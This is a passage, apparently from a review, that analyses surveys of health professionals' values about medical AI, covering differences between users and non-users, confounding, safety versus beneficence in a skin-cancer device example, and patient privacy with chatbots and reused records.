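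The most enthusiastic group, the physicians who planned to use AI, had therefore not yet used it in their work, and the users were close to the middle. If enthusiasm came only from using AI, the planners should have scored below the users. Keen physicians may seek AI out and find it somewhat less impressive than they had hoped. Some users may also never have chosen it, because their department bought the software for everyone. The planners were also less sceptical than physicians who did not plan to use AI, with mean ranks of 276 and 219, where higher means less sceptical.

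Familiarity with medical AI made the largest difference. Physicians who called themselves very familiar with it had a mean rank of 324 on enthusiasm, compared with 170 for those who were not familiar. But familiarity is closer to knowledge than to experience, since a physician can follow the research without having a system in her clinic. Enthusiasm may also lead to familiarity, because someone who already likes AI has more reason to read about it. Among the 197 respondents who did research, those working on AI were much more enthusiastic than those who were not.

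Chief physicians were less sceptical than residents, doctors still training in a specialty (mean ranks of 277 and 211). A chief physician may have more say over which systems the department adopts and how it uses them, which would make a loss of control less likely. Men were slightly more enthusiastic than women. Heinrichs and colleagues found no notable differences by age, years of experience or discipline.

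The result for discipline is only weak evidence that specialty doesn't matter. Radiologists made up 303 of the 498 respondents, partly because the German Radiological Society helped to distribute the survey. Only 33 respondents were surgeons, 33 were specialists in internal medicine and 31 were anaesthesiologists, and comparisons between groups this small can detect only fairly large differences. Nearly 95 percent of the sample said they were interested in medical AI, so there were very few physicians without that interest among either the users or the non-users.

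In the survey, 82.5 percent of respondents were worried about liability for errors and 75.7 percent about a lack of transparency. These figures cover the whole sample, so they can't show whether physicians who used AI had different concerns from those who did not.

Chen and colleagues' survey of two US health systems ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and had 2,235 respondents. They grouped staff by how often they used AI at work: 162 used it every day, 372 once a week or once a month, and 991 less often. They then compared how the three groups expected AI to affect their pay, enjoyment of work and productivity over the next five years.

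Daily users were the most optimistic. Their odds of expecting more enjoyment, rather than no change, were 3.7 times those of weekly and monthly users. The same ratio was 2.4 for higher pay and about 2 for higher productivity. Rare users were more pessimistic than weekly and monthly users, with 0.29 times the odds of expecting more enjoyment and 2.9 times the odds of expecting less. Chen and colleagues adjusted these ratios for age, gender and whether the respondent was a physician.

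Respondents' expectations about pay and enjoyment are weak evidence of their ethical priorities. A nurse may expect AI to make her job more pleasant and still put patient safety first. Chen and colleagues compared physicians' concerns about AI with those of other staff, but did not compare concerns by how often respondents used AI.

The effect of age differed between the three countries. In the US survey, staff aged 29 or under seldom used AI and expected less from it than older colleagues did. In Romania, regular users were on average nine years younger than non-users, and 29 of the 36 residents were regular users. In Germany, age made no notable difference. Age is probably a proxy for the kind of job people do. A young doctor who writes many discharge letters has an obvious use for a drafting program, while a young receptionist or nurse may have had little reason to try one.

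In *Trust in and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine*, Shevtsova, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 papers and reports and condensed the factors they found to affect trust in medical AI and its acceptance into 19. In April and May 2022 they asked people to rate each factor's relevance from 1 to 5, once for trust (believing that a system will do what it promises) and once for acceptance (being willing to use it). The system's performance scored highest for trust, at 4.83, and clear accountability scored highest for acceptance, at 4.80. Clinicians' knowledge of AI scored 4.50 for trust and 4.73 for acceptance.

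However, only 22 people took part, of whom 18 were researchers and three were hospital staff. Eighteen respondents completed the questions on trust and 15 completed those on acceptance, so a one-point change in one person's answer would move an average by about 0.06. Most factors scored above 4, so their order means little. The survey recorded respondents' familiarity with clinical AI but did not compare ratings by familiarity. The high score for clinicians' knowledge shows that these respondents believe knowledge affects trust, but it is not evidence that it does.

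### A comparison with people who build AI

Outside medicine, Jakesch and colleagues asked people with and without a professional connection to AI about the same list of values in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They recruited a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 people whose work involves AI. After removing respondents who failed more than one attention check, they analysed responses from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively.

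Besides picking five of twelve values (see the previous section), respondents rated the importance of seven of the twelve in particular situations. In one, a clinic's AI system predicts from medical records whether patients have a disease, and the clinic automatically adjusts thousands of treatment plans. The others involve bank loans, advertising and film recommendations. Each respondent rated some of the seven values in some of the situations, from not important to extremely important.

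People who work on AI rated the values lower on average than the census sample did. Jakesch and colleagues estimated the difference for each value with a regression that controlled for the situation, gender, ethnicity, age, education, political views and some kinds of experience. On a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1, the AI workers rated accountability 0.10 lower, transparency 0.09 lower, privacy 0.08 lower, and safety and fairness each about 0.06 lower. The two groups did not clearly differ on performance and barely differed on autonomy.

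These differences are modest. One step on a five-point scale equals 0.25 here, so even the gap for accountability is less than half a step. Some of the differences may come from how people in technical jobs use rating scales. Such habits can't explain why AI workers chose different values when they had to pick five, because everyone had the same number of picks.

Familiarity with machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, had no clear association with any of the seven ratings. People familiar with user research, which studies how people experience a product, gave higher ratings to privacy, performance, fairness and transparency. These results make it harder to attribute the AI workers' lower ratings to their technical knowledge alone. Their workplace, their recruitment or the kind of person who enters the field could all contribute. Of the 175 AI workers, 156 responded to an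 open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company.

People who build diagnostic AI are a poor stand-in for doctors who use it. A builder can examine the training data, change the model and decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cancers. She sees the system's performance as averages over thousands of cases. A doctor who uses the system usually can't do any of this. He sees one result at a time and has to decide whether to act on it for a patient whose history he knows.

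Doctors and builders also have different responsibilities. A doctor has a professional duty to the patient and may have to answer for a wrong diagnosis, while a builder's obligations are mainly to an employer and its customers. This could affect how they read the same question. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that, in an accountable system, developers and operators are held responsible for its effects as far as possible. More accountability of this kind means a greater burden for builders, but for doctors it could mean that someone else shares the blame. Builders could therefore rate accountability lower than clinicians do even if both groups cared equally about patients getting redress.

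People can also use a system without knowing much about how it works. A radiologist who has read ten thousand scans with the help of AI software and an engineer who built that software but has never seen a radiologist at work could both be called "experienced with AI". A survey that uses only that phrase will not distinguish between them.

### Why users and non-users might differ

If users of medical AI have different priorities from non-users, one possible explanation is that using it changed their views. A doctor who has worked with a program for a year knows which errors it makes and how easy they are to catch, so a vague fear may become more specific. Repeated use without visible harm can also make a risk seem smaller than it is. Use may also increase concern, for example if a system advertised as accurate keeps raising false alarms.

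Alternatively, the people who took up AI may have already favoured it. The best evidence for this is the enthusiasm of the German physicians who had not yet started using AI, although it comes from a single survey. Such selection is especially likely with consumer chatbots, which doctors can use without anyone's approval. It should be weaker where a hospital builds AI into software that everyone has to use.

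Specialty and seniority could also explain the whole difference. Radiologists have more AI systems to choose from than psychiatrists, and they had their own views about errors and responsibility long before AI arrived. A variable that affects both use and values is called a confounder. The Romanian groups differed sharply in seniority, with residents making up 52 percent of the regular users but only 10 percent of the non-users.

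More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but researchers often favour the first. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that heavy use of medical AI was the strongest predictor of optimism among 2,708 Chinese physicians, and concluded that differences in exposure cause the differences in optimism. But the physicians reported their use and their opinions in the same questionnaire, so the answers fit equally well with optimism leading physicians to use AI more. Chen and colleagues also wrote that greater exposure increases optimism, although elsewhere in the paper they left open which comes first.

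Stoiacovici and colleagues found that respondents who perceived a greater risk to confidentiality were less likely to be regular users, even after adjusting for age, sex, profession, training, knowledge of AI and other attitudes. Each additional ten points of perceived risk was associated with about half the odds of regular use. The adjustment makes it less likely that age or profession explains the whole difference, but it doesn't show whether worry kept people from using the program or using it reduced their worry.

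The same researchers used a second method, overlap weighting, to compare how burdensome the two groups found their paperwork. They first estimated each person's probability of being a regular user from characteristics such as age and profession. They then weighted each user by one minus that probability, and each non-user by the probability itself. A young resident with a 90 percent chance of being a user would have a weight of 0.1 if she was one and 0.9 if she was not. This gives more weight to people who resemble members of the other group.

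Before weighting, regular users scored 7.8 points lower on burden than non-users. After weighting, the gap was 4.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 12.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may have come from other differences between users and non-users. The weighted comparison was only as precise as a comparison of about 29 users with 34 non-users, because people with few counterparts in the other group received little weight. Nobody has yet published such an analysis for a ranking of values. Neither method can adjust for factors the questionnaire did not cover, such as whether a doctor's supervisor encouraged her to use AI.

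Recruitment also distorts the comparison, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI tend to find it interesting. This probably affects non-users more than users, who have something to report even if the subject bores or annoys them. The non-users who respond may therefore be more favourable to AI than other non-users, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

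### A worked example and a better study

An invented survey of 100 doctors shows how sampling error and confounding enter such a comparison. Each doctor chooses the most important values from a list. Accountability is among the choices of 28 of the 40 who use AI and 33 of the 60 who do not. That is 70 percent against 55 percent, a gap of 15 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 60) ≈ 0.097,

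or 9.7 points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly minus 4 to plus 34 points. The data are compatible with users choosing accountability slightly less often than non-users, and also with a difference so large that it would matter to anyone designing a system. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points at these levels, the survey would need about 160 doctors in each group.

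A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show what caused the gap. Suppose each of the 100 doctors is either a radiologist or a family doctor.

| | Users who chose accountability | Non-users who chose accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 of 32 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Family doctors | 4 of 8 (50%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| All | 28 of 40 (70%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Users of AI choose accountability 15 points more often than non-users because most users are radiologists, who choose it more often. Within each specialty, users and non-users give exactly the same answers. Giving AI to all of a hospital's family doctors would therefore not make them more concerned with accountability.

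Surveying the same people before and after they start to use AI would be an improvement, and Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend such studies. Each doctor is then compared with herself, so her specialty and temperament are the same both times. But other things may change between the two surveys. If a court ruling on AI errors made headlines in that time, both users and non-users might rate accountability as more important.

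A trial that randomly selects who receives the system first would best separate the explanations. A hospital group could ask staff on 40 wards to rank a list of values, give the system to 20 randomly chosen wards, and ask everyone again six months later, before the remaining wards receive it. If the share ranking accountability first rose by 12 percentage points on the first 20 wards and by 4 on the others, the estimated effect of introducing the system would be 8 percentage points. Random selection makes the two groups of wards similar on average in specialty, seniority and attitude, and also in characteristics that nobody measured.

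The comparison has to include everyone on the wards that received the system, whether or not they used it. Leaving out those who ignored it would bring back the selection problem, because the remaining staff would be the keener ones. The researchers can measure that selection directly from the first round of answers. If staff who later took up the system had already ranked accountability differently from colleagues on the same wards who did not, using it can't explain that difference. The researchers would also need to analyse the results by ward, because people who work together influence one another, so 200 nurses on 40 wards don't provide 200 independent answers.

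Such a trial would need to word the values so that all respondents understand them in the same way. Jakesch and colleagues tested their wording in four pilot surveys and replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because people did not understand the original terms well. Their definitions could be a starting point, and *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of people who build AI agents, has reused them. A trial with health professionals would probably need "benefit to the patient" in place of "social good", since a treatment can help one patient without doing much for society.

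Finding wards without AI may soon be the hardest part of studying how experience affects answers, since most physicians in the American Medical Association's survey already had some form of AI in their practice. The remaining non-users are likely to be an unusual group, so comparing them with users will reveal less about the effect of experience. Researchers could still randomise the introduction of a particular new system, or compare staff who receive it with and without training, but they would be measuring the effect of one more system on people who already have experience of others.

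## Safety and beneficence

Health professionals tend to put the effect on patients at or near the top of what they value in medical AI, but this effect involves two separate duties, helping patients and not harming them. "Safety" can refer to either duty, or to something else, such as a system's accuracy.

### Definitions

Non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, forbids actions such as prescribing a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. Beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, includes preventing and removing harm and providing benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes rules of non-maleficence as prohibitions that people must follow impartially and that can justify laws. Rules of beneficence require positive action and usually demand more, but people need not always follow them impartially, and breaking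 them rarely justifies punishment. For example, a surgeon must not injure anyone but need not operate on everyone who might benefit.

Preventing harm therefore counts as beneficence, although most people would call it safety. For example, a company that adds an allergy warning to its prescribing software acts for the patient's good, while a doctor who heeds the warning avoids causing harm.

The philosopher Bernard Gert held that people's only general duties are not to cause harm, and that helping others is an ideal rather than a duty. He accepted that professional roles bring further duties, so a doctor must help her patients. But on his view, a company that decides not to develop a cancer detector has done nothing wrong. Most moral philosophers consider both helping and not harming to be obligations.

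Definitions of safety differ in whether they describe a condition of care or a property of a system. The WHO's *Patient safety* (2023) defines it as the absence of preventable harm, together with a reduction in the risk of unnecessary harm "to an acceptable minimum". It lists diagnostic errors among the common sources of harm, so a missed cancer counts as a safety failure. *AI Trustworthiness in the Perioperative Period for Patients with Serious Illness*, a review of AI around the time of surgery, puts more weight on engineering. Its definition of AI safety covers measures to ensure that a system is reliable, robust and working as intended, with as little risk as possible to patients, clinicians and the health system.

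US law takes a third approach. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The US Code also requires regulators to weigh benefit against risk. A device can therefore be legally safe even if it harms some patients.

### A device that finds more cancers and causes more needless referrals

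A tool that catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsies would be judged differently under these definitions. One example is a handheld device that uses light and an AI algorithm to assess suspicious skin lesions. In the *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025), 108 primary care physicians judged lesions with and without it. They referred 91.4 percent of cancers with the device, compared with 82.0 percent without it. The share of harmless lesions they correctly did not refer fell from 44.2 to 32.4 percent.

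If 1,000 patients each had one suspicious lesion, and 100 of the lesions were cancers, the study's percentages would give these numbers.

| | Without the device | With the device | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers referred | 82 | 91 | +9 |
| Cancers missed | 18 | 9 | −9 |
| Harmless lesions referred | 502 | 608 | +106 |
| Harmless lesions not referred | 398 | 292 | −106 |

The device causes about 11 needless referrals for each additional cancer it finds. If 200 of the lesions were cancers, the figure would be about five. A dermatologist will dismiss some of the harmless lesions on sight, but others will lead to a biopsy, with a small wound and an anxious wait for the result.

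A strict duty of non-maleficence counts against the device, because doctors who use it will put more healthy people through needless procedures. Finding the nine extra cancers doesn't offset this, because it is a benefit and the duty only concerns harm that doctors cause. Beneficence favours the device if finding one more cancer does more good than 11 needless referrals do harm. This is plausible for melanoma, which can kill quickly, but less clear for slow-growing skin cancers. The WHO definition counts both missed cancers and avoidable biopsies as harm, so it also requires weighing one against the other.

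Few doctors apply non-maleficence in its strictest form. Beauchamp writes in *beneficência* that a physician who professes to "do no harm" usually means to do more good than harm, not to avoid all harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI-enabled skin cancer device for physicians who are not dermatologists. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that, in a trial with 1,579 lesions, the device on its own flagged 95.5 percent of cancers, compared with 83 percent for primary care physicians. The device correctly cleared only 20.7 percent of harmless lesions.

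### What respondents may mean by "safety"

A doctor who picks "safety" from a list may be thinking of accuracy, absence of harm or proven benefit. If she means accuracy, her view of the skin device depends on how accuracy is measured. In the example above, the share of all lesions that physicians handle correctly falls from 48 to 38 percent, because most lesions are harmless. But the study's measure of overall performance rose from 0.708 to 0.762. That measure is the chance that physicians would judge a randomly chosen cancer more worrying than a randomly chosen harmless lesion.

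A health professional who wants absence of harm needs to know what happens to patients after each kind of error. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, a study of an AI tool for screening colon biopsies, notes that accuracy figures seldom show this. Two tools can make the same number of mistakes, but one may miss early cancers and the other harmless polyps. A health professional who wants proven benefit will look for evidence that patients live longer or suffer less. The skin study compared physicians' decisions and confidence, not patients' later health.

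Interviews suggest that professionals use "safety" in several of these ways. In *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, clinicians talking about patient safety mentioned experts checking AI results for accuracy, AI noticing things that staff overlook, and formal certification. The systematic review *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* found that professionals named better patient safety as a reason to adopt AI and potential harm to patients as one of the most frequent reasons not to. A respondent could therefore give "safety" a high score because they hope AI will prevent errors or because they fear it will cause them.

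A chatbot's answer can be accurate but still unsafe because of what it leaves out. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested chatbot answers about shingles. Every chatbot had a median accuracy score of 4.00, yet the researchers classed 66 of 230 answers as potentially unsafe. Many of these omitted a safeguard, such as advice to seek urgent care when shingles affects the eye. The study assessed only the answers, not whether they harmed patients.

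The Welsh survey's free-text questions did not use the word "safety". Pruski and colleagues asked professionals for their top facilitator and top barrier, and for two more of each. The most common top facilitator was evidence that the technology works, and the most common top barrier was unintended or negative consequences. Across all the answers, evidence was still the most frequent facilitator, followed by humans remaining in charge and good patient outcomes. Among the barriers, however, concerns about data and algorithms were now more frequent than unintended consequences.

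Proven benefit and absence of harm are thus both prominent. Some respondents also wanted AI to be 100 percent accurate before anyone used it on patients, a standard that no diagnostic test meets. The themes are broad, and "unintended consequences" could include anything from a wrong diagnosis to a loss of clinical skills. One researcher sorted all the answers, starting from themes that AI software had suggested, and a second researcher checked a fifth of the answers.

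### Risks reported by 600 Chinese physicians

*Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* took its survey items from interviews. In June and July 2024, the researchers asked 36 experts what ethical risks AI poses in medicine, what causes them and how to reduce them. Twenty were clinical experts, 11 specialised in ethics, three in digital information and two in law. The researchers sorted 536 passages about risk into 15 types, using the WHO's six principles as a reference, so the list reflects the WHO's vocabulary as well as the experts' own.

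They grouped the 15 types into five categories:

- physiological risks, meaning wrong diagnosis and improper treatment;
- psychological risks, such as patients' anxiety about AI;
- data and privacy risks;
- social risks, including unclear liability, loss of trust and unfairness;
- economic and sustainability risks, such as cost and energy use.

The researchers had held back six of the interviews to test the categories, and found nothing in them that required a new category. Eleven experts then helped turn the risks into 21 statements. Between June and August 2024, physicians in 19 provinces rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The table shows some of the results, with the statements shortened.

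| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights | 76.0% |
| Accountability is unclear after an AI misdiagnosis | 75.7% |
| Stored data may leak | 72.8% |
| Uncertainty about AI raises doubts among patients and families | 72.3% |
| AI treatment errors endanger lives | 52.2% |
| AI diagnostic errors delay treatment | 51.3% |
| Medical waste from AI harms the environment | 38.5% |
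| AI taking over clinical roles causes anxiety | 28.5% |

The two statements closest to safety drew much less agreement than those on data and accountability. But the statements measure concern rather than importance, so a physician who values safety may still disagree that AI errors delay treatment if she thinks such errors are rare. The accountability statement describes a case where a misdiagnosis has already happened, so she can agree with it without believing that misdiagnoses are common.

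In a regression analysis, physicians with specialised AI training rated all 15 risks higher than untrained physicians did. The difference was clear for eight risks, including diagnostic error, privacy leaks and unclear liability. Physicians whose hospital had an ethics review process for AI also saw more risk of wrong diagnosis and improper treatment. Physicians unfamiliar with medical AI saw less risk of diagnostic error than those familiar with it. Training may teach physicians about risks, but worried physicians may be more likely to seek training, and hospitals that use more AI may provide more training and ethics review.

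Most of these differences are small. The coefficient for training on diagnostic error is 0.23, or about a quarter of a point if the units are those of the five-point scale. As a group, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because 27 of the 120 coefficients in the analysis were significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about six.

Physicians with 15 years of service or less appear to see a greater risk to patients' trust, but the reported coefficient is 4.37. Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so this figure is either an error or in some other unit. The paper is also inconsistent about the comparison group for ethics review, which is physicians at hospitals without such review in the text but physicians who did not know whether their hospital had it in the table. The regression left out whether respondents had used AI in diagnosis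 or treatment, as 55 percent had, so it can't add to the evidence on users and non-users.

### Concerns and requirements of UK doctors

*Healthcare ethics and artificial intelligence* (Warrington and Holm, 2024) reports an online survey of UK doctors that received 272 responses between January and March 2024. Warrington and Holm excluded 61, mostly because the respondent had not finished the survey or was not a UK-registered doctor, and analysed the other 211. About a third of those who gave a specialty were foundation doctors, who are in their first years after medical school, and only 10 were general practitioners.

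The paper's abstract lists patient safety among the doctors' concerns, but none of the 11 statements about concerns mentions it. The closest statements are about bias against some groups of patients, which worried 66 percent, and AI setting priorities, for example by sorting referral letters, which worried 54 percent. Legal responsibility and commercial use of patient data worried more doctors. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much UK doctors worry about safety, but better evidence of what they want in place before AI is introduced into their work.

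| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| There must be a legal framework for AI in health care | 98% | under 1% |
| The national body that evaluates treatments must issue guidelines on AI tools and evaluate them | 94% | 2% |
| Employers must offer all doctors AI training | 91% | 2% |
| AI should always be able to explain its decisions | 88% | 7% |
| There must be a separate consent process for AI | 60% | 18% |
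| Hospitals should introduce AI faster because its benefits outweigh the risk | 23% | 54% |
| AI should make simple decisions about patients without a doctor | 17% | 72% |

Nearly all the doctors wanted AI tools to be evaluated, which resembles the Welsh professionals' wish for evidence. But they could have had any of the three meanings of safety in mind, because an evaluation could measure a tool's accuracy, look for harm or test whether patients do better.

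Only the statement about faster introduction addresses the balance between benefit and harm, and it combines the claim that the benefits of AI already outweigh its risks with the claim that AI should be introduced faster. A doctor may accept the first claim but reject the second because her hospital's computers can barely run the existing software. The 54 percent who disagreed with the statement could have rejected either claim.

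UK doctors who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were generally less in favour of regulating it, while physicians in China who had training in AI or were familiar with it saw more risk. Both findings can be true, because a doctor can learn more about the risks and also become more confident that she can manage them. The measures also differ, since the UK doctors judged their own knowledge and only 7 percent had any formal training in AI.

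### Whether safety should come first

The WHO calls "First, do no harm" the most fundamental principle of any health service. One argument for giving safety priority in medical AI is that the other values depend on it. Patients can't make an informed choice about a system if nobody knows how often it fails. Keeping a medical record private does little for a patient if the diagnosis in it is wrong. Holding someone accountable can't reverse a patient's death, and fair access to a dangerous system exposes everyone to the danger.

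This is a good argument for a minimum safety standard, but it doesn't show that more safety should always take priority once a system has met that standard. Suppose one system makes one serious error in 10,000 scans and another makes two. If the first system's vendor sold patients' scans to advertisers, a hospital could reasonably choose the second system.

Setting the minimum level of safety also requires a judgement about benefit. Doctors accept severe side effects from a drug that cures leukaemia, but not from a cold remedy. If the acceptable level of risk depends on how much good a treatment does, safety and beneficence presuppose each other.

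Another argument for putting safety first is that the people harmed are not the people helped. In the skin cancer example, nine patients benefit and 106 others have a needless referral, and one person's survival does not compensate another for a scar. One reply is that nobody knows beforehand who will be in which group. Each patient with a suspicious lesion has about a 1 percent chance of benefiting from the device and about an 11 percent chance of a needless referral because of it, and many would accept those odds. This reply is weaker if the false alarms fall mainly on an identifiable group, such as people with many moles, because they would bear most of the harm from finding other people's cancers.

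The main objection to putting safety first is that keeping a useful tool from patients also harms them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built around this idea. It uses 100 cases drawn from primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions in these cases for benefit and harm. A system makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one.

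Across 24 AI systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the systems. Judging AI only by its harmful recommendations would therefore miss most of the severe errors and make doing nothing appear perfectly safe.

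Comparing AI with doing nothing is a weak test, however, because patients without AI still have a doctor. The same researchers' randomised study of 101 US physicians offers a more useful comparison. Physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than with conventional resources, though they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. No patient received the treatment, so the results measure potential harm as judged by specialists. The automated grading also often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it.

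*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six language models, shows that which model looks safer can depend on which errors are counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harm by commission (harmful advice) and 1.13 for harm by omission (missing advice), where higher is worse. Mistral Large scored 0.61 and 0.86, so it did worse than GPT-5.2 on commission but better on omission.

Pruski and colleagues asked respondents whether they would rather have AI wrongly recommend a treatment or wrongly fail to recommend one. Most answered "I do not know". Opponents of AI were evenly split between that answer and preferring that AI omit the treatment, and only a few preferred a wrong recommendation. However, only eight of these opponents were professionals.

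The uncertainty is understandable, because the question did not name a treatment. Wrongly recommending a week of antibiotics is usually less serious than failing to treat sepsis, but needless chemotherapy can be worse than a short delay in treating a slow-growing tumour. Professionals who rank beneficence first and non-maleficence second may have no general preference between the two errors, so their ranking is a poor guide for setting a system's alert threshold. Neither the Chinese nor the UK questionnaire asked about harm from not using AI in care.

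The strength of the objection depends on the tool and the clinic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential account on which people have a duty to help when someone is at risk of a serious loss, the help is necessary and likely to prevent it, and helping would not impose significant costs on the helper or burdens that outweigh the expected benefit. A rural clinic whose patients wait six months for a dermatologist would have a fairly strong duty to offer the skin device if good evidence showed that it improved their health. A clinic next door to a dermatology department would have a weaker duty, because its patients can get an expert opinion without the device. If nobody has tested whether the device improves patients' health, neither clinic can say that it is likely to prevent a serious loss, and the case for running a trial is stronger than the case for offering the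 device.

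## Privacy and confidentiality

A health professional who selects "privacy" in a survey may mean several things. Confidentiality is the professional's duty not to reveal what she learns about a patient while caring for him. Privacy is the patient's claim to decide who has information about him. Data security means measures such as passwords and encryption that keep outsiders from getting the information. Consent to reuse is the patient's permission to use the information for something other than his own care. A hacker who steals hospital records violates patients' privacy even if no professional has broken confidentiality. Strong passwords also do not prevent a doctor from breaking confidentiality by gossiping about a patient.

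### A note in a chatbot and a reused record

A doctor might paste a discharge note with the patient's name on it into a public chatbot and ask for a shorter version. Elsewhere, a hospital might use thousands of records, with the names removed, to improve a tool its doctors already have.

| | Named note in a public chatbot | Records reused without names |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Broken, unless the patient agreed | Kept, if nobody can work out who the patients are |
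| Privacy | The patient loses control over who has the information | The patient may have no say in how others use it |
| Data security | Depends on the chatbot company | Depends on the hospital and any outside developer |
| Consent to reuse | Matters if the company trains its software on the text | The main question |

The doctor breaks confidentiality as soon as she sends the note, because the chatbot company has no part in the patient's care and no agreement with the hospital to protect his information. Stopping the company from training on her text would prevent reuse but not the disclosure. Using a chatbot that her hospital had approved for patient data would be different. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes one that a children's hospital launched for its staff in November 2023, designed to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

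A worker at Johns Hopkins, a US university and hospital system, uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool. Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI tool* that the organisation investigated the upload and offered credit monitoring. This can warn patients if someone opens an account in their name, but it can't make a disclosed diagnosis private again.

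In the second case, confidentiality depends on whether removing names hides who the patients are. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, studied a similar problem with chatbots, where a doctor leaves out the patient's name but adds details over several messages. They measured k-anonymity, where a patient's k is the number of people in a population who share every detail disclosed so far. A k of 1 means the details fit only one person.

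The researchers took 5,000 patients from a set of 133,262 computer-generated records and revealed up to 11 general details about each, one at a time. They began with age (by decade), gender and race, and went on to diagnoses and the main drug. None of these details is among the 18 kinds of identifier that hospitals must remove under the most common US method of de-identifying records. Revealing age alone reduced the median k, the number of records that match the revealed details, from 133,262 to about 13,700. After all the details were revealed, 79.9 percent of patients had a k below 5, and 64.6 percent were unique. Patients who fell below 5 typically did so after seven details, or after four if the rarest were revealed first.

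To identify someone with a low k, an outsider would also need the conversation and a database to match it against. In a population ten times as large with the same mix of characteristics, each k would be about ten times as large. But real notes often contain far more than 11 details. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's reused records. Even if nobody could identify the patients, some might object to the purpose, for example if the hospital were helping a company build a product.

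### The American Medical Association's surveys

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In the first survey, AMA (2023), 1,081 physicians rated how important 18 attributes would be in bringing AI tools into their practice. On a five-point scale, 87 percent gave one of the top two scores to assurance of data privacy by their own practice or hospital and their records vendor. The same share gave these scores to not being liable for the errors of AI models, 86 percent to coverage by their usual malpractice insurance, and 84 percent to validation of safety and efficacy.

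The AMA published two figures for privacy assurances from its 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians: 85 percent in the report's chart and 87 percent in the press release, *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*. In 2026 the figure was 86 percent, just behind validation of safety and efficacy at 88 percent. Sampling error alone could move each figure by about two points, so demand for privacy assurances has hardly changed.

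Because these percentages come from ratings, they don't show that physicians value privacy as much as safety, or more than fairness. In 2026 a majority of physicians called 19 of the 21 attributes important. The order at the top also depends on which scores one counts. In 2026 validation was ahead of privacy on the top two scores combined, but more physicians gave the highest score to privacy (70 percent) than to validation (66 percent).

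Physicians can also consider a condition for adoption important for purely practical reasons. In 2023, good integration with electronic health records scored 84 percent, the same as validated safety, and a timely return on investment scored 71 percent, ahead of dealing with bias at 68 percent. Physicians are unlikely to care as much about software compatibility as about patients' safety, despite the equal scores. Privacy assurances may also appeal to physicians for practical reasons, since they can protect physicians from blame as well as protect patients.

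The 2026 survey did include one ranking, of seven regulatory actions that might increase physicians' trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Clear liability rules came first, with an average rank of 3.0. Requirements to get patients' consent to the use of AI (4.7) and to tell patients about it (4.8) came last. None of the seven actions was specifically about data protection, so the ranking can't show how privacy would have ranked. Consenting to the use of AI in one's care is also different from consenting to the reuse of one's records.

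US physicians have remained pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy as their use of it has grown. In the AMA's 2023 figures, 41 percent expected AI to harm patient privacy and 15 percent expected it to help. By 2026 the share with at least one AI use in their practice had risen from 38 to 72 percent, yet 41 percent still expected harm to privacy and 13 percent expected help. Over the same period, expectations for the patient-physician relationship went from slightly negative to slightly positive. Regular users in the Romanian hospital worried less about confidentiality than non-users did, but the AMA figures don't show that US physicians as a whole became less worried about privacy as use grew.

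Much of the concern about privacy depends on who provides the tool. In 2026, 71 percent of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for tools provided by their institution. An approved tool can solve the confidentiality problem in the discharge note example, but it can still leak data, and the vendor may want to reuse the data.

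All of these questions mentioned privacy, which may have prompted some of the concern. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of 1,006 UK general practitioners, found no privacy concerns in the doctors' written comments. But the Turkish doctors in Kahraman and colleagues' interviews brought up privacy more often than anything else.

### Sharing data to improve a tool already in use

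Pruski and colleagues asked respondents in Wales whether they would in principle agree to share health data to improve an AI tool that was already part of care. The overwhelming majority of AI's supporters agreed, as did most undecided respondents, while opponents overwhelmingly refused. Although only eight of the professionals were opponents, the difference between them and the 93 supporters was statistically significant.

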